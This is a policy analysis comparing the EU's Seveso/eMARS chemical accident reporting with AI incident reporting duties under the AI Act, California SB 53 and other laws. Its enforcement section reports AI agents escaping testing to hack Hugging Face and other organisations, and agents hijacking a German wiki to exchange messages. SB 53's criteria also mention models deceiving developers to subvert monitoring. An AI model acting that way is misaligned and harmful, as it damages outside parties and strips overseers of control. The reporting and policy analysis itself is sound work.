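# The EU major-accident reporting system as a template for international AI incident databases

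## How the EU reports chemical accidents, and what is collected on AI incidents

Since 1982, European law has required governments to report major chemical accidents to a central register so that people in other countries can learn from them. The register is now a database called the Major Accident Reporting System, or eMARS. National authorities write the entries, which describe fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial sites, along with their causes and the lessons investigators drew.

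Collections of AI incidents, roughly events in which an AI system leads to harm, are much newer than the EU's system for reporting chemical accidents. Some rely on news reports and volunteers, others on recent laws that require companies to report. It is an open question whether parts of the chemical system would also work for sharing AI incidents between countries. There seems to be no detailed published comparison of the two, so any answer has to draw on separate research about chemical accidents and about AI.

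### From Seveso to three directives

On Saturday 10 July 1976, pressure rose in a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan. The plant made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides and fungicides. A safety disk burst, and a cloud containing TCDD, an extremely toxic and persistent dioxin, drifted over the neighbouring towns, above all Seveso. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) names increased production rates and inadequate management of procedures as contributing causes. *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk* lists 447 cases of skin lesions or chloracne (a skin disease that dioxin causes), more than 3,000 dead animals and 220,000 people under medical surveillance.

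According to the United Nations University's *A moral paradox*, the plant's managers told local authorities the next day that a "cloud of herbicide" had escaped, perhaps with other toxic substances, and sent samples to Switzerland. By 14 July children had skin symptoms and small animals were dying. That same day, according to a later account by the parent company Roche, ICMESA's technical director learned that the samples contained traces of dioxin. The authorities heard of it only much later. It took ten days for anyone to publicly identify the dioxin, and another ten before it was clear what to do. The United Nations University account suggests that a law like the later directive would probably have prevented the first delay. Trichlorophenol plants had also had accidents before 1976, so there was already experience to share.

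Six years later the Council of the European Communities, in *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), set common rules for hazardous industrial sites. Seveso was the main prompt, though a 1974 explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough in England also influenced the content. The law included accident reporting from the start so that, according to its preamble, the European Commission, the Community's executive, could analyse the hazards using information from member states.

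Articles 10 to 12 set out the reporting procedure. The manufacturer had to inform the national authority immediately after a major accident (Article 10), and the member state had to inform the Commission as soon as possible (Article 11). The Commission had to keep a register for the member states, with a summary of each accident, an analysis of its causes, the experience gained and the measures taken (Article 12). Under Article 13, authorities and the Commission could use the information only for the purpose for which they had requested it. The Council of the European Communities also had an economic motive, since differing national safety rules could distort competition in the common market.

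CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS* reports 178 accidents from 1984 to 1993, when the Community grew from ten members to twelve. That is one or two accidents per country per year, which is not much for a national inspectorate to learn from and suggests why pooling reports made sense.

Lawmakers have replaced the directive twice, keeping the duty to report accidents each time. Seveso II, adopted in December 1996, followed the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in a crowded neighbourhood. It introduced controls on building homes near hazardous sites, and Porter dates its obligations on industry and public authorities from February 1999. The current law, Seveso III, is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012). The European Commission says it has tighter provisions on public information, land-use planning and access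 to justice than its predecessors, and stricter inspection standards.

### The route of a report

Suppose a fire in a refinery's storage tank causes three million euros' worth of damage on the site. The directive calls the refinery an establishment, meaning a site that holds dangerous substances above set quantities. The European Parliament and Council placed the first duty on the operator, who must inform the competent authority, the national body that supervises such sites, as soon as practicable. The operator must also report the circumstances, the substances involved, the emergency measures, and any available data for assessing the effects on health, the environment and property.

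The authority then checks the accident against Annex VI, which lists the criteria for accidents that a member state must report to the Commission. This fire qualifies because one of the criteria is damage of at least two million euros inside the establishment. Under Article 18, the state must file its report within one year of the accident. If the investigation is still running, the state can file preliminary findings and update them later, and it can withhold its analysis while a court case is in progress. The report must include the operator's full name and the address of the site.

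An official files the report through an online form. The European Environment Agency's *Reporting of major accident information under the Seveso Directive (eMARS)*, a manual for a March 2025 test version of the form, describes each tab. For the refinery, the official would record that the accident involved a fire, select storage as the stage of operation, and enter the name and quantity of each substance. The menu of causes has five types: human, organisational, plant or equipment, external, and other. Other tabs cover the emergency response and any injuries and damage on and off the site. Under "lessons learned", the official must choose at least one theme from a fixed list and write a free-text account. Automated checks mainly catch empty mandatory fields, so they do not measure how careful the analysis is.

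Until the end of 2025, reports went to the Major Accident Hazards Bureau (MAHB), a unit of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The European Environment Agency took over responsibility for the database in January 2026. According to the agency's *About the Industrial Safety site*, the required content of a report has not changed.

A safety engineer at a similar refinery in another country can then read about the fire. Anyone could search, filter and download the published reports on the bureau's website, and a Commission service had translated reports into English since 2011. The public version left out company names and locations, although the state had supplied both, so the engineer would not learn which refinery had burned. The European Commission said this was meant to keep authorities and operators willing to report honestly, since a culture of blame around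 the database would greatly reduce sharing. Investigation, internal review and translation took about three years on average. Countries outside the EU can also file reports voluntarily if they belong to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, or to the United Nations' economic commission for Europe.

The number of records is small for the size of the industry. The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports 11,059 establishments for 2022, about a third of them in Germany. eMARS had 87 published records of events from 2019 to 2022: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one "other" event. That is about one published major accident a year for every 700 establishments.

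These counts exclude accidents still under investigation and reports still being processed, which probably explains much of the drop from 24 major accidents in 2021 to six in 2022. The European Commission's conclusions give an average of 22 major accidents a year for the period, but 62 accidents over four years is between 15 and 16 a year. The figure of 22 fits only if one counts all 87 records. eMARS uses "near miss" for events on EU sites that fall short of the definition of a major accident, and some of those may have done damage. Elsewhere the term means an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

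### What counts as an AI incident, and who collects them

The OECD has tried to settle the vocabulary for AI. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of four kinds:

- injury or other harm to people's health;
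- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, so near misses count as hazards, not incidents.

This definition is very broad. Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under health, disinformation and hate speech under rights, and financial losses under property. They also allow that many small incidents may add up to a serious one. The 1982 directive started from a much narrower definition, "a major emission, fire or explosion" that got out of control during industrial activity. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define AI incidents differently, counting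 near misses, and note that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025.

Most well-known AI incident collections depend on the press, volunteers, or both. The AI Incident Database takes submissions of alleged incidents from the public, filters them and publishes the result. Most of its top contributors come from civil society. The OECD automates this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD built an AI system to pick out the events that involve AI incidents and sort them by characteristics such as country, sector, severity and type of harm.

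In early December 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. That this is far more than the 87 records in eMARS does not show that AI reporting is further along, because the two systems record different things. A chemical record is an authority's account of one accident, usually written after an investigation, while an entry in the monitor can be much less than that. One entry, dated 1 December 2026, is titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI" and concerns a warning rather than an accident. Counts based on media reports also depend on what editors choose to cover, so the count for a type of harm can fall without the harm becoming rarer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how media attention shifts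 between them.

Other collections are based on a legal duty to report. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as large language models that can be used for many different tasks. A Chinese regulation of August 2023 requires AI service providers to open channels for users to report problems, and to report illegal content to the government. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead to any of four listed kinds of harm. At the time, legislators in California and New York were considering bills, and the United Nations' AI advisory group had called for a global reporting system.

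Public AI incident databases and legally required reports have largely different strengths. Anyone in any country can read the AI Incident Database, but its editors depend on what outsiders know. Wei and Heim conclude that such databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents. A report required by law can include what the company found in its own logs, but it goes to an authority in one jurisdiction. eMARS has both strengths, because the law requires the reports and readers abroad can use them.

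### The argument from chemicals to AI

People who design AI incident reporting already borrow from older industries. According to Wei and Heim, proposals for voluntary reporting most often use the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model, and sometimes the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. Their study covers nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In eight of them, they found reporting systems, official or otherwise, in addition to any independent databases.

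Chemical accidents are not among the nine cases. The closest case is pesticides, but those reports concern farm workers and consumers harmed by a product, not explosions at the plant that made it. The chemical industry appears only in a list of sectors with near-miss reporting. This gap matters because eMARS is unusual. Wei and Heim observe that reporting mandates tend to serve accountability, learning systems tend to be voluntary, and systems that pursue both goals are rare. Reporting to eMARS is compulsory for EU member states, yet its declared purpose is learning.

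Their study also gives an example of a reporting system that fared badly when another industry borrowed it. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme for trains, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the failure to a lack of industry support. They expect similar trouble in AI, where competition discourages companies from sharing information and there are almost no labour unions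 like those that help run some of the aviation programmes.

So it is not enough to point at a feature that works for chemicals and recommend it for AI. The argument needs more steps:

1. The feature does a certain job in chemical accident reporting.
2. It does that job under certain conditions.
3. Those conditions also hold for AI incidents.
4. The feature would therefore do the same job for AI incidents.

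Step 1 fails if a feature looks impressive in the directive but does little in practice. Step 2 fails if it leaves out a condition that matters. The railroad programme shows how easily this can happen, because it copied the neutral host and the confidentiality, but these did not make companies willing to join. If step 3 fails, the feature may still be worth having for AI in some altered form, but the experience with chemicals is no longer evidence for it.

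Five features of the chemical system could be copied in an international AI incident database. A legal duty to report is meant to ensure that reports are filed even when nobody wants to write them, and reporting thresholds determine which events warrant a report. A central technical bureau compares reports from many countries. The form records causes in fixed categories, so an analyst can compare a fire in Spain with one in Poland. Published lessons are meant to inform the people who run hazardous sites.

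Step 3 will be hardest to establish when AI harm is spread thinly across many people in different places, when it is non-physical, such as a loss of privacy or an unfair loan decision, or when attribution is difficult, meaning that it is hard to show that a particular AI system contributed to the harm. Chemical accidents can pose similar problems. The dioxin at Seveso was invisible, and almost twenty years later researchers still had no conclusive evidence of its effects on people's long-term health, although everyone knew from the beginning which factory it had come from.

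## The legal duty to report, within a country and between countries

The Seveso III Directive contains two reporting duties. Under Article 16, a company must report to an authority in its own country, and under Article 18, a government must report to the European Commission. Any country can copy the company's duty into its own AI law, and several jurisdictions have. The government's duty is harder to copy because someone must be able to enforce it against governments.

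### Two duties, with an investigation in between

Article 16, which the European Parliament and Council wrote, does not set a deadline in days for the operator's first report. The operator must then explain how it will limit the accident's medium- and long-term effects and prevent a recurrence, and must correct its account if later findings change it. Each member state decides on the penalties.

Article 18 gives the state up to a year to report because it requires more information, including the authority's analysis and recommendations. In the meantime, Article 17 requires the competent authority to gather, by inspection, investigation or other means, the information it needs for a full analysis of the technical, organisational and managerial aspects of the accident. An official with the power to enter the site has therefore normally had a chance to check the company's account before anyone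 abroad reads it.

It matters who writes the record mainly because a company that has just had an explosion faces compensation claims and perhaps prosecution, so it has a motive to blame a faulty valve rather than years of skipped maintenance. At Seveso, the plant's technical director knew about the dioxin well before the authorities did. An authority has less to hide, but if its inspectors visited the plant a month earlier and saw no problem, the accident reflects badly on them too. The authority also depends on the company for much of its data.

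Having officials write the reports probably also affects which events reach the database. The European Environment Agency invites officials to file accidents that meet the Seveso criteria and others that are "interesting for lessons learned". Few companies would volunteer an embarrassing accident just because others could learn from it.

Article 21 of the directive requires the Commission to keep a database that rapidly shares member states' reports with all the competent authorities. A Spanish authority that files a report can therefore expect to read Polish ones. Countries outside the EU that file voluntarily have no deadline and break no rule if they send nothing.

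### What AI laws require

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for two groups of companies. Article 73 is for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. Article 55 is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office, a Commission body, enforces the rules on those models. In the United States, California passed a law called SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Set out in the same terms as the Seveso duties, the main rules look like this:

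| Rule | Who reports | To whom | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, Article 16 | Operator of the site | National competent authority | As soon as practicable | Each member state decides |
| Seveso III, Article 18 | Member state | European Commission | Within one year | No fine in the directive, but the Commission can take the state to court |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authority in the country of the incident, or the AI Office for some providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National penalties, or fines from the AI Office |
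| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
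| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Internet regulators, sector authorities or police | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most others | Existing cybersecurity law |

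The Chinese rules in the table date from November 2025 and are not specific to AI. They would cover a hacked AI service, but probably not a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice. China's 2023 AI regulation contains a separate duty to report illegal content.

Every AI rule in the table concerns a company's report to a regulator, so the fair comparison is with Seveso's Article 16, not with the one-year deadline that makes the AI deadlines look strict. None of these rules requires a public authority to investigate and then send its own account to other countries.

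Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the Seveso route, in which a company reports to a national authority and the authority reports to the Commission. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 73*), the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. That authority must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. The Commission therefore gets a notification soon after the event, but the article contains no later duty to send an analysis or any lessons.

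The provider also investigates the incident. It must assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is sensible because a provider can change its system quickly. Still, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification, when it may have little evidence beyond the provider's own account.

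The legal text for general-purpose models is shorter. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55 to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A code of practice from July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay": two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Its content is the closest in AI law to that of an eMARS record, but again the company writes it.

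### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended text has a more awkward result for incident reporting than the general delay to the high-risk rules that summaries tend to describe. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), for example, reports that obligations for many high-risk systems move from August 2026 to December 2027.

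The Omnibus changed the starting date of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but not of Article 73, which is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III. That rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The most natural reading is that the reporting duty is in force but does not yet bind anyone. A regulator could argue otherwise, but it would have to fine a company on the basis of a category that has not taken effect.

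The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the European Union extended this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years if its maker did not change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus removes AI in machinery from Article 73 and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

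The preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. A duty to report requires a competent body to receive the reports, and such a body was easier to find for chemicals. Britain, for example, already had a Health and Safety Executive when the 1982 directive was adopted.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the report will usually go to the AI Office. The Office must then inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If a provider based in Ireland sells a system that causes harm in Poland, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority, but the new paragraph doesn't require it to tell the Polish one. Under Seveso, by contrast, the state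 where the accident happened must report it.

The Omnibus strengthened the penalties for this group. Article 73 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so for most providers the penalty for not reporting depends on national law. The AI Office can now impose those fines on this group for breaches of any applicable provision, including those not on the list.

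### The first enforcement

This delay does not affect Article 55, so the first enforcement has concerned general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

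By October the AI Office wanted more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had reached the internet during testing and hacked outside organisations. It found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission had to ask for the number of incidents because it was not getting it from incident reports.

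In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that there is no clear reporting duty for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, because the model was unreleased and the test internal. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from testing as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report,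 says a Commission official took a different view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* offers a simpler argument that the break-in was reportable. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had reporting duties anyway. This seems a safer basis than the laboratory analogy because it does not depend on reading the research exemption narrowly. However, it would not apply to a future incident if every model involved were unreleased. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

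The Seveso rules do not have this problem. A site counts as an establishment because of the dangerous substances it holds, whether or not it has sold any of them. An AI law that followed this pattern would place the duty on whoever has a sufficiently capable model. California's law comes fairly close, since its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train such a model. Huxiu notes that development is also a trigger in Illinois, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment.

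On 14 October, the day Virkkunen spoke in Dublin about the EU's requests, the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny takes this from an Axios report that relied on one person familiar with the matter. The demand is a step towards disclosure, but it covers named companies on one occasion and creates no standing duty for other companies to report incidents.

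### Does compulsion make companies less candid?

People may tell a regulator less when the report can be used against them, and a company's lawyers will want to remove every sentence that sounds like an admission. A duty to report may also discourage companies from investigating. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, so a company can delay its report, up to the 15-day limit, by being slow to look for the cause.

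The worry is more serious for AI than for eMARS because the declared purposes of reporting differ. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists both early warning and clear accountability for providers as objectives of reporting. A provider that files a report therefore helps the authority hold that provider responsible.

Other companies may also draw a lesson from OpenAI, which disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the public and to the AI Office and now faces a possible formal investigation. But keeping quiet would have been risky too. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. It did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later. If OpenAI had not done so, the break-in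 might have been recorded without the name of the company or model responsible.

Voluntary schemes remove the threat of a fine, but they let the company decide what to leave out. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. OpenAI introduced its own reporting framework in September 2026. Such schemes can start quickly, and a company may write more freely to its peers than to a regulator. But the AI Office had voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and still had to ask for more.

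A legal duty does not guarantee a prompt or useful report. OpenAI has filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay. The spokesperson said reports must be "precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take.

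The usual way to encourage candid reporting is a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report promptly and honestly from some of the consequences. The Commission's template for general-purpose models offers a weak version. Filing a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal, but the Commission can still fine the company over the facts in it.

Aviation has stronger protections for people who report. An American pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Under a 2014 EU regulation, airlines and their staff must report certain safety events. Member states must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe negligence. A legal duty to report can therefore coexist with a safe harbour. China's cybersecurity rules also combine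 the two, with lighter treatment for operators who took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time.

These examples apply only partly to AI. Aviation rules mostly protect individuals such as pilots and controllers, whereas an AI incident is reported by the company that built the system. Exempting a company from a fine for its own carelessness is a much larger concession than exempting a tired pilot. It seems easier to defend a narrower rule under which the regulator could not use a prompt report as evidence for a fine, but could still investigate and punish what it established independently. Employees could have fuller protection. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has already launched a whistleblower tool.

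Candour matters more for AI than for chemicals because an AI developer may be the only one who knows about an incident. A refinery cannot hide a tank fire from the town next to it, so a chemical reporting law mostly has to draw out the details of accidents that people already know about. According to the Euronews account in Bot Mutiny, the independent experts who advise the Commission raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported. Raising the fine would do little about unreported incidents unless regulators could also find them, through inspections or staff who speak up.

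### What binds governments

If an EU member state stopped filing accident reports, the Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can rule that the state has broken EU law and fine it if it still does not comply. In 2010 the Court ruled against Spain under the Seveso rules because the country had not drawn up emergency plans for the areas around some of its hazardous sites. The same procedure covers failures to report accidents.

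Outside the EU, states have accepted weaker commitments on chemicals. The preamble to Seveso III refers to a United Nations convention on industrial accidents with cross-border effects, which the EU approved in 1998. The convention requires a country to warn its neighbours of an accident that could affect them. This helps during the emergency, but the duty does not extend to sending an analysis to countries that were never in danger. A dispute goes to an international court or arbitration only if the countries involved have accepted that.

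Inside the EU, the state's duty to report carries over fairly well to AI, because national authorities will have to pass Article 73 reports to the Commission and will be subject to the same Court. Beyond the EU, no treaty obliges governments to send one another reports of AI incidents. This is a serious gap because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and many other leading developers are Chinese. Step 3 of the argument from chemicals to AI therefore fails for Article 18, at least worldwide.

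The company's duty to report can make up for some of this. One country's law is enough to cover a refinery, which stays in one place. An AI company sells in many countries, and each can require it to report incidents as a condition of doing business there. The EU's AI Office, for example, can question OpenAI without the US government's consent. Because there are only a few dozen providers of general-purpose models, several governments could agree on one form and each require companies to file it, without setting up a court with authority over governments. This would work less well for incidents involving models that a company does not sell abroad.

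Each government would then hold its own confidential copy and would need separate permission to share information with the others. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have made suitable confidentiality arrangements, but the AI Office may use what it collects under its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the Act. California's SB 53 allows officials to forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign authorities.

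According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Virkkunen has said that Brussels is raising global AI rules in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to happen again. A full treaty would take years, but the AI Office could agree confidentiality arrangements with a few foreign regulators sooner. These would allow governments to share reports without requiring them to.

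## Which events must be reported

A duty to report also needs a rule about which events count. A harm-based threshold depends on the amount of damage, such as a death or €2 million in ruined equipment. An event-based trigger depends on the kind of event, whether or not it caused harm. The Seveso III Directive uses both. AI laws in the EU and California rely mostly on harm, and in 2026 it was often unclear whether companies had to report incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers.

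### The criteria in Annex VI

A chemical accident has to pass two tests before a member state must report it. It has to be a "major accident", which the European Parliament and Council defined as an occurrence such as a major emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments at an establishment, involves a dangerous substance and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. Serious danger is enough, so a toxic cloud that happens to miss everyone can still qualify. The accident also has to meet at least one of the criteria that the European Parliament and Council listed in Annex VI:

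| Type of effect | Lowest level that counts |
|---|---|
| Substance involved in a fire, explosion or accidental discharge | 5% of the amount that puts a site in the directive's upper tier |
| Death | One person |
| Injury | Six people inside the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Homes outside the site | One home damaged and unusable |
| Evacuation or confinement | More than 2 hours, and at least 500 person-hours |
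| Loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone | More than 2 hours, and at least 1,000 person-hours |
| Permanent or long-term damage to land | 0.5 hectares of protected habitat, or 10 hectares of more widespread habitat, including farmland |
| Significant or long-term damage to water | 10 km of river or canal, 1 hectare of lake or pond, or 2 hectares of delta, coastline or open sea |
| Significant damage to groundwater | 1 hectare |
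| Property damage | €2 million inside the site, or €500,000 outside it |
| Effects in another country | Any, if the accident directly involves a dangerous substance |

Person-hours are the number of people multiplied by the number of hours. If the police evacuate 100 people for six hours, the total is 600 person-hours and the state must report the accident. If the same people can go home after four hours, the total is 400 and this criterion does not apply. An evacuation of 10,000 people for 90 minutes comes to 15,000 person-hours but is too short to count.

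The reporting thresholds are lower for harm outside the site. An accident must be reported if it puts one neighbour or six workers in hospital, and the threshold for property damage outside the site is a quarter of the threshold inside. A plausible reason is that the company and its staff have some control over the plant's risks, while the neighbours have almost none.

The first row of the table is an event-based trigger. The European Parliament and Council set the upper-tier amounts separately for each substance, and 5% of them gives very different reporting limits:

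| Substance | Upper-tier amount | Reporting limit (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol and other petroleum products | 25,000 tonnes | 1,250 tonnes |
| Ammonia | 200 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 25 tonnes | 1.25 tonnes |
| Phosgene | 750 kg | 37.5 kg |
| Methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal | 150 kg | 7.5 kg |
| TCDD, the dioxin that escaped at Seveso | 1 kg | 50 g |

The limit for petrol is 25 million times the limit for TCDD. An official can often apply the rule using the plant's stock records, without waiting for doctors or insurers to assess the damage. This helps with a substance like TCDD, whose long-term effects are hard to establish.

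Member states "must" notify the Commission of events that meet any of the numerical criteria in Annex VI. Under the annex's second part, they "should" also notify it of other accidents and near misses that they think are of particular technical interest for preventing major accidents or limiting their consequences.

Officials often use the criteria that do not depend on injury. The European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) counts 87 records for 2019 to 2022 and lists the quantity of substance, interest for lessons learned and property damage as the most common grounds for reporting. One accident can meet several criteria. Thirty-five accidents passed the €2 million limit for on-site damage. Deaths occurred in 21 events and injuries in 22. Even if no event involved both, at least 44 of the 87 records describe events without casualties.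 A rule based only on death and injury would therefore have excluded at least half of the eMARS records for those years.

The criteria apply only to accidents within the directive's scope. The directive does not cover transport by road or rail outside the sites, so if a chlorine tanker crashed on a motorway and killed several people, no one would have to report the accident to eMARS.

### Serious incidents in the AI Act

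Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for companies that use AI systems, summarises them as any of the following, whether the incident leads to them directly or indirectly:

- death or serious damage to someone's health;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
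- serious damage to property or the environment.

Three of these categories cover much the same harms as Annex VI but set no numerical thresholds. A refinery manager can look up whether €2 million of damage is reportable, while an AI provider has to judge whether the same loss is "serious", and two providers could reasonably disagree. The fundamental rights category has no equivalent in Annex VI. In this summary, an infringement of those rights does not have to be serious to be reportable, so one unlawful rejection of a job applicant could in principle qualify.

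The definition has no equivalent of the quantity criterion or the invitation to report near misses. A malfunction that nearly disables a power grid is not a serious incident if an engineer stops it in time.

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with practical examples, to clarify the definition for high-risk systems, and asked for comments by 7 November. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the approach is meant to align with the OECD's incident monitor and its common reporting framework. The guidance does not seem to be final yet, but the delay matters less because Article 73 probably does not bind anyone until December 2027.

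A harm-based threshold only partly serves the draft's aim of early warning, because the warning comes after harm has occurred. Reporting the first death from a faulty medical system, for example, may help prevent a second.

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that the Commission's separate guidance for general-purpose models clarifies that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. This is a significant addition because a breach is defined by what happened and may do little measurable damage. However, the guidance is not binding, so a company could argue in court that Article 3(49) does not cover breaches.

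### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
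- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from 2027.

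These figures are very high by the standards of chemical reporting. The accidents in eMARS from 2019 to 2022 killed 40 people in total, according to the European Commission, though a chart in the same document adds up to only 24. A rule that required reports only for accidents with more than 50 deaths would have produced none in those four years. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the government would learn little new from reports limited to massive damage or loss of life.

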